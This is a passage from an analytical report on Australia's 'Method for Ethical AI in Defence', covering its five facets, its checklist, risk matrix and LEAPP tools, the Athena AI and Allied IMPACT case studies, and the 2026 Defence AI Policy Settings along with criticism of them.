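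The disclosure is full, and there is no sign that the arrangement changed the findings. Still, a free trial with a defence department is useful to a new company. The people who built the platform also make the claims about its benefits, such as that quieter participants contribute more, and they cite their own earlier events. An independent evaluation would have been more valuable than the declaration.

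### The five facets and their topics

After the workshop, the organisers consulted DSTG, the ADF and the TASDCRC and compared the remaining hypotheses with existing ethical frameworks. They settled on 20 topics and grouped them into the five facets. The Method does not show which topics came from the participants' votes and which came mainly from the later consultation.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
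|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Command, education |
| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Confidence, transparency, effectiveness, resilience, human factors, integration, scope |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Test and evaluation, safety, authority pathway, misuse and risks, supply chain, sovereign capability (less reliance on foreign suppliers), data subjects (the people whose data a system uses) |
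| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Accountability, explainability |

#### Who is in command of an AI?

Australian doctrine holds commanders accountable for what they do and fail to do. Participants asked how this applies when software shapes a decision. The person in command might be the programmer, the buyer, the officer who deployed the system or the one who relied on it. One suggestion, taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was to share responsibility among everyone whose actions helped cause the outcome.

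Devitt and her co-authors also warn of "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A human operator can absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Sharing responsibility would protect that operator. But if a dozen people each hold a small share, a commander may find it easy to treat a wrongful death as somebody else's fault, and the Method does not specify how large each share should be. The participants' most practical answer was education. Officers study human behaviour so that they can lead people, and they would need to understand AI before they could manage it.

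#### Should an AI report how confident it is?

In discussing governance, participants considered whether an AI that gives advice should also report a confidence level. Such a number can be hard to interpret. Many image classifiers end with softmax, a calculation that converts the system's scores into values that add up to 1. Suppose a classifier can label objects only as tanks or trucks and is shown a tractor. It still has to divide the 1 between "tank" and "truck", and it might give "truck" 0.9. That figure compares the two classes but doesn't measure whether the object belongs to either.

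The Method says that developers must obtain this second kind of confidence by other means. Participants also could not agree on what a commander should do with a report of 65 per cent confidence, or on whether the figure would describe accuracy or reliability. They left the topic for further research. That seems right, because a precise-looking number may lead people to trust a system more than they should.

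#### Testing a system that keeps learning

Perez told Australian Defence Magazine that the biggest lesson of the workshop was the importance of testing. Engineers normally test equipment by listing the conditions it will meet and the correct response to each, but an AI system may face far too many combinations of conditions to list. If it also keeps learning in service, it will differ somewhat from the version that passed the test.

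Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, write that Australia has committed to such reviews for all new means and methods of warfare.

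Lawyers can make that judgement only if they know how the weapon will behave. A weapon that keeps learning after they approve it could later choose targets differently. Participants suggested testing throughout design and use, including against an enemy trying to deceive the system. A large enough change in behaviour would seem to call for a new legal review, but the Method sets no threshold for one. Much of what the eight tables discussed also falls outside Article 36. Software that recommends promotions, for example, is not a weapon, so any check on it has to come from elsewhere.

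The trust facet also covers AI that helps people to make lawful decisions, which the organisers called the "authority pathway". Their main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter. Devitt and her co-authors suggest that software might have prevented this by combining the evidence and showing the captain other explanations for it.

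The paper's own footnote weakens the example. The ship's computer had recorded the airliner's civilian signal, but several crew members remembered a military one. The captain was fighting off speedboats and expected a coordinated attack. Because the ship already had the correct information, a better tool would have had to change the crew's minds quickly. The Method does accept that there may be no time to weigh several scenarios.

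#### Recognising a red cross

The workshop's most concrete proposal, under the law facet, is to use AI to recognise protected symbols and signs of surrender. The Method cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which happened even though the charity had given military forces the hospital's location. Galliott and Jason Scholz, a co-author who was head of the TASDCRC at the time, had already argued for "MinAI", or minimally just AI. Such a system would block plainly wrong attacks, for example by diverting a missile when it detects a red cross, but would not judge which attacks are right.

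The proposal's strength is that it is modest. If MinAI misses a symbol, the weapon does what it would have done without it. However, an enemy could paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. The Method says that faking a symbol to fool an AI would be perfidy, a violation of the law of war, and that designers must expect deception. But some armed groups already use ambulances as bombs, so the law will not stop everyone. Crews might also check targets less carefully if they believed the weapon would do it for them.

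De-escalation, the other topic in this facet, is more speculative. Participants thought that uncrewed systems might calm a crisis because shooting one down kills nobody. Their example was President Trump's decision in June 2019 to call off a strike on Iran planned in response to the loss of a drone. The Strategist raises the opposite possibility, that leaders may use force more readily when machines replace soldiers. One cancelled strike doesn't show which effect is larger.

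#### "Rewinding" a decision

Participants wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision and find out what happened when something goes badly wrong. Australian law already requires government departments to keep records of certain decisions. Devitt and her co-authors want records for AI to cover the system's data, training, testing, decision models and actions, as well as its users' training.

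Records of this kind can show what a system received and what it did, but they may not show why, because parts of an AI's reasoning can remain opaque even to experts. Participants did not decide whether the developer, the user or the AI itself must supply the evidence. They did point out that a decision made under uncertainty can be defensible and still turn out badly. A good record would let investigators judge the decision by what people knew when they made it.

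### Comparison with other frameworks

A table in an appendix to the Method compares the five facets with five other works: the Australian Government's eight AI Ethics Principles for civilian use, the IEEE's guidelines, the principles that the US Defense Innovation Board proposed for the American military, and two academic reviews of AI ethics guidelines. The row for law has "No equivalent" in four of the five columns, including those for the Australian and American principles, and is blank in the fifth.

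Devitt and her co-authors attribute the gap to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and use only the force needed for a legitimate military purpose. A bank or hospital that buys AI has no such duties, so it makes sense that civilian principles leave them out.

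The American case is different, because US forces have to obey the law of war whether or not a list of AI principles mentions it. The table also makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because the organisers placed the IEEE's principle on internationally recognised human rights, which is a legal matter, in the responsibility row.

The other four facets are less distinctive because they closely resemble the American principles, which say military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Responsibility, traceability and governance are facets with nearly the same names as three of these principles, and the appendix places the other two principles under the fourth facet, trust. The Defense Innovation Board published its list on 31 October 2019, two months after BetterBeliefs closed. The organisers say they took existing frameworks into account, and the resemblance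 suggests that the American list influenced their headings at least as much as the votes did.

Contestability, one of the eight Australian civilian principles that Devitt and Copeland list, fits Defence badly. It means that people significantly affected by an AI system should be able to challenge its use or output. An enemy soldier cannot appeal against a targeting decision, and secrecy may prevent even Defence's own staff from seeing how a system used their data. Participants thought Defence should work out where such challenges are possible and tell the Australian public where its rules differ from civilian ones.

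## What does the Method ask developers to do, and has Defence adopted it?

The Method gives developers three documents to complete: a checklist, a table of ethical risks and, for higher-risk projects, a formal Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). Researchers and one company have tried parts of it, but no public record shows that Defence has made any of the three compulsory. In March 2026 Defence published its own rules on AI, which resemble the Method in many places but do not cite it.

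The Method was never Defence policy. Its title page describes it as a report on a workshop that "does not represent an official position of Defence", and Devitt and colleagues noted that the tools were still under internal review. Defence does not appear to have published the outcome. When the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the Method, Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then Head of Air Force Capability, said that applying the tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman (now the MQ-28 Ghost Bat) would help Defence explore autonomy and AI. Defence does not seem to have reported whether the aircraft's developers ever used the Method.

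### The checklist

The checklist has six items. Developers should:

1. describe the military context in which they expect people to use the AI
2. explain what types of decision it supports
3. explain how it works with its human operators and what protects it against misuse
4. explain which framework they will use
5. employ experts in fields such as military ethics, law and human factors
6. use suitable verification and validation, which means checking that the system matches its specification and that it does what its users need.

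The first three items make developers write down things they might otherwise leave vague. For a detector like AI-Search, developers would have to state whether the software only draws the crew's attention to an object or also determines which areas the crew can ignore, in which case a missed raft matters much more.

The fourth item is ambiguous. A footnote refers developers to lists of principles, such as the Australian Government's, but the chapter also discusses moral theories such as Kantian ethics and consequentialism. A list of principles and a moral theory would lead to very different answers. The checklist also has no pass mark, so a developer can complete all six items without showing that the system is acceptable.

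### The risk matrix

The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is a table with one row for each project activity and eight columns. Devitt and colleagues include a completed row on unjust bias:

| Column | What the developer writes | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The work under way | "AI project activity" |
| Ethical issue | The issue the activity is meant to address | Identify and reduce unjust bias in the algorithm |
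| Risk | The risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue | High |
| Actions | Specific steps | Evaluate bias and carry out "de-biasing" |
| Timeline | Dates | First and second quarters |
| Outcome | The intended result | Less risk to the project, for example through more "stakeholder buy-in" |
| Assignee | Who is responsible | "Stakeholder #1" |
| Status | Progress | 50% complete |

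This is only an illustration, but it leaves out the hardest parts of the job, which are identifying the people the bias would harm and deciding how to measure it and how much is tolerable. "50% complete" measures how much of the planned work is done, so a team could reach 100 per cent and still have a biased system.

The risk column has a more serious flaw, because developers rate the danger to the project and not to the people affected. If software for recommending promotions underrates one group of personnel and nobody notices, the project may still meet its deadline and budget. A developer could then honestly rate the risk as low, even though people in that group would be passed over. The rating captures harm to people only when that harm also threatens the project, for example through a scandal or a failed legal review, or when fairness is one of the project's objectives.

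Other parts of the Method partly make up for this. The facets include safety and the people whose data a system uses, so a developer can enter either as an ethical issue. The experts the checklist requires would probably also want to know who could get hurt. But none of the three tools has a place to list the people affected or to rate how likely and severe the harm to them would be.

The matrix is better at assigning responsibility because it lists a responsible person, a deadline and a status for each ethical issue. This makes it harder for a team to agree that a problem matters and then leave it to someone else.

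### The LEAPP

The LEAPP is a document that a contractor would write and deliver to Defence. It repeats most of the checklist and adds the machinery of a large defence contract. The contractor would have to set out:

- the environments in which the software will work, the decisions it will make or support, and its safeguards against misuse
- the ethical frameworks and the legal and ethical experts behind the design
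- the design milestones at which legal and ethical tests will take place, and the methods for those tests
- how it will manage and monitor subcontractors
- how it will divide functions between people, hardware and software, and work out what training operators and maintainers need
- how it will answer the questions posed by the five facets, such as "Who is responsible for AI?"

A contract could also require a working group on legal and ethical assurance. Defence would use the plan to follow the contractor's progress and prepare its own work, including Article 36 reviews. This could be useful because lawyers would learn how a weapon behaves while engineers could still change it.

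A project needs a LEAPP when its ethical risk assessment is "above a certain threshold", but neither the chapter on the tools nor the draft template sets one. Devitt and colleagues also describe the plan as a tool for "larger programs", but size is a poor guide to ethical risk, since a small targeting tool can be more dangerous than a large payroll system. If Defence based the threshold on the ratings in the matrix, the threshold would share their focus on the project's objectives.

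The template was unfinished. The only applicable document it lists is an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with "XXXX" in front of the title, apparently as a placeholder.

### Athena AI

Athena AI, a Brisbane company, makes software of the same name that helps military operators recognise people and objects they must not attack. The software looks for protected symbols, non-combatants and signs of surrender or injury, then alerts the operator. It is close to the "MinAI" that Galliott and Scholz proposed, and its developers used their idea from the start of the project in 2018.

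Roberson, Bornstein, Liivoja and colleagues (2022) describe the work in *A case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems*. A former military legal officer first wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions made with limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then discussed how software might apply the law of war and the rules of engagement, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. To find problems with the data, the team used the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, a set of prompts about issues like bias and what happens when a system mislabels something. The team recorded the risks it found in an ethical risk matrix and reviewed them at every project milestone.

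Roberson and colleagues report that people kept legal and ethical responsibility for decisions, and that developers could trace each neural network to its training data and test results. They also credit the process with winning business for the company. The case study shows that a small company can maintain a risk matrix throughout a real project. It is much weaker evidence that the matrix made the software safer, because it gives no error rates, no example of a completed row and no comparison with a project that had no matrix. The team still planned further testing, including an independent evaluation by DSTG's human factors researchers.

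The authors were also far from independent. Devitt and Scholz had co-written the Method, Stephen Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and four of the six authors belonged to the TASDCRC, which had helped to design the system's ethical and legal support. Some of the project's methods had become tools in the Method, so Athena AI could not be an independent test of it.

### One operator, many vehicles

DSTG's trial was more critical of the Method. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the Method to an imagined command-and-control system based on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, Allied IMPACT let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. An uncrewed vehicle usually needs about four people, so 17 might otherwise have needed about 68.

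The operator of Allied IMPACT calls a "play", a short command such as "search an area", and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. Another module takes the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released. Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a version for real operations that would also track the operator's voice and eye movements and show less information when the operator was overloaded.

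The study took one person about eight weeks. Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, read documents, watched a demonstration and interviewed six experts, two of whom, Devitt and Shanahan, were the study's other authors. Gaetjens then examined the system under each of the Method's 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios to illustrate the most serious risks. The study used a modified checklist, but not the matrix or the LEAPP, and nobody tested the scenarios.

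Even so, the topics revealed specific problems. If the software hides information from an overloaded operator and that information turns out to be vital, it is unclear whether the operator should be held responsible for the result. The same problem arises when an operator can see a better course of action but the software has no play for it.

Gaetjens and colleagues identified three gaps in Defence policy:

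- **Accountability:** Defence needed to clarify when operators and commanders would answer for decisions made by or with AI, and how much they would have to understand for that to be fair.
- **Education:** operators, commanders and designers needed training that matched their responsibilities.
- **Data:** Defence needed a policy on collecting and using data for AI.

They acknowledged that they had not had time to examine existing policies thoroughly, so Defence may already have covered some of this ground.

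For the Method itself, they suggested rating each of the twenty topics from 1 (minimal or no relevance) to 3 (a significant risk to deal with before deployment) and concentrating on the 3s, because twenty are too many to cover in every project. They wanted a glossary, a guidebook with worked examples, and a few questions on each topic to connect the facets to the tools. They noticed that "accountability" in the Method mostly means keeping records, and recommended a broader treatment of who answers for outcomes. Their other proposals included new topics on data and on people's ability to challenge an AI's output.

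The study calls the Method "comprehensive and effective". Devitt contributed to both works, which makes this praise less persuasive and the criticisms more so. Gaetjens also changed the procedure considerably along the way. The study counts this flexibility as a strength, but it means two assessors could reach different results for the same system.

### Whether contracts have required a LEAPP

It is unclear whether any Defence contract has required a LEAPP. Devitt and colleagues planned to send the template to Defence and industry for comment before Defence considered it for contracts. The Athena AI case study does not mention a LEAPP, and its authors argued in 2022 that responsible innovation in the defence industry would need mandates, for instance in purchasing and testing. They would have had little reason to argue this if a LEAPP had already been a standard requirement. Individual contracts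 might still contain one, but Defence rarely publishes the detailed documents in which it would appear.

### The 2026 Policy Settings

Defence spent several years without a public AI policy of its own. Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that the Australian Government's first policy on its own use of AI, in 2024, left out Defence and the intelligence agencies. The Australian Department of Defence later published its own policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). The document has a 2025 copyright line, but Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported that it was released on 19 March 2026.

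The Settings apply to the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency. They cover every kind of AI at every stage from research to decommissioning. They require Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles and apply controls in proportion to the risk. Under the principles, AI must be accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed so that people can detect and correct unintended bias and harm.

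The most concrete part is the requirement that every AI capability have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it at its current stage of life. This officer records and accepts the capability's risks and limits, chooses how people will control it and makes sure users have suitable training. When a capability moves from purchase into service, for example, a different officer takes over, and Defence must document the transfer. Officers can delegate authority but not accountability, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

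This partly provides the framework that Gaetjens and colleagues wanted, and it makes it harder to place all the blame on the last person to touch the controls. It doesn't settle how much an operator must understand before it is fair to hold that person responsible. Commanders' accountability is also somewhat uncertain. In *From hardware to algorithms*, a Defence Connect podcast (Veñegas 2026), Defence's chief data officer and its AI strategist discuss keeping commanders accountable for outcomes. But the Settings' examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who oversee equipment and don't usually order attacks.

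Defence set up the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre in 2024. The centre governs the use of AI and develops ways to monitor compliance. It is also supposed to accelerate the use of AI, which could conflict with its governance role when gathering safety evidence delays a useful system. InnovationAus (2024) described a "hub and spoke" arrangement, with a small permanent staff that drew on experts from across the services. A centre that small would have to rely heavily on project teams to check their own work.

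### The Settings and the five facets

The Settings overlap with every facet, though they turn the Method's open questions into duties:

| Facet | Closest part of the Settings | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Accountable principle; Accountable Officers | The Settings place responsibility on an identifiable official at each stage |
| Governance | Proportionate controls; Defence AI Centre | The Settings let the Accountable Officer choose the form of human control |
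| Trust | Reliable and secure; bias and harm mitigation | The Settings do not discuss supply chains or reliance on foreign suppliers |
| Law | Lawfulness | The Settings cover all legal duties but do not mention protected symbols or de-escalation |
| Traceability | Explainable principle; documented transfers and delegations | The Settings require a traceable link between inputs and outputs |

No facet of the Method is devoted to the human-centric principle, which requires Defence to consider the planned, likely and potential effects of AI on people. Controls must also be proportionate to the likely and potential consequences. Together, these requirements correct the main weakness of the risk matrix, although the Settings, like the matrix, provide no scale for rating those consequences.

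The overlap does not show that Defence based the Settings on the Method. Defence says the 2024 government policy and the values in Australia's 2019 AI ethics framework informed its principles. Its list of related documents also includes international declarations on military AI, but not the Method. Devitt and colleagues had compared their facets with the same 2019 framework, so a common source could explain much of the resemblance. People who drafted the Settings may still have read the Method, which was meant to aid future policy.

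### Criticism of the Settings

The main complaint is that the Settings do not explain how Defence will carry them out. *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (The Conversation, 25 March 2026) called them "more like a statement of intent". The article found little on how the services would meet the requirements, who would monitor them or what resources they would have. It also noted that the Settings rely on testing as a key control without explaining how to test military AI, which can behave unpredictably in the field.

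The criticism is fair because outsiders cannot judge unpublished controls, though a short policy can leave the details to later instructions, and Defence may have some that it has not published. The Conversation pointed out that Britain had appointed responsible AI officers across its Ministry of Defence and published a progress report. The United States had a detailed implementation strategy by 2022, but its government shifted the emphasis to speed and lethality in January 2026, so a detailed plan does not guarantee that a government will keep to it.

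The same article praised the Settings for mandating legal reviews of AI in weapons. The praise is somewhat generous, since Article 36 already required Australia to review new weapons. The Settings add an instruction for personnel to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity.

The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* looks at the problem from the perspective of electronic warfare (EW), the contest to use and disrupt radio and radar signals. It supports the risk-based approach and the inclusion of the most advanced AI models, but questions how the traceability and accountability duties will work in practice.

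Other critics worry about the pace of spending. According to Aina Turillazzi's April 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, the ADF pays for AI largely through its budgets for networks, data and command systems. That probably makes AI harder to supervise than if it were bought separately. In The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), Turillazzi argues that AI can speed up a crisis so much that leaders have to decide before they have complete intelligence. Operators under pressure may also stop weighing the evidence and merely confirm what a machine recommends. Turillazzi wants fixed points at which people must review a recommendation before anyone acts on it, audits of high-stakes decisions and a public statement of what Australia will not automate. The Settings already include reviews after incidents, but audits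 could also catch poor decisions that happened to turn out well.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the Settings "the right policy" but cites The Conversation's finding that they give little detail on implementation. It adds that the ADF manuals commanders would use for targeting and the law of armed conflict are still under review, and do not yet settle what standard applies to a soldier who has seconds to approve an AI recommendation from an ally's system.
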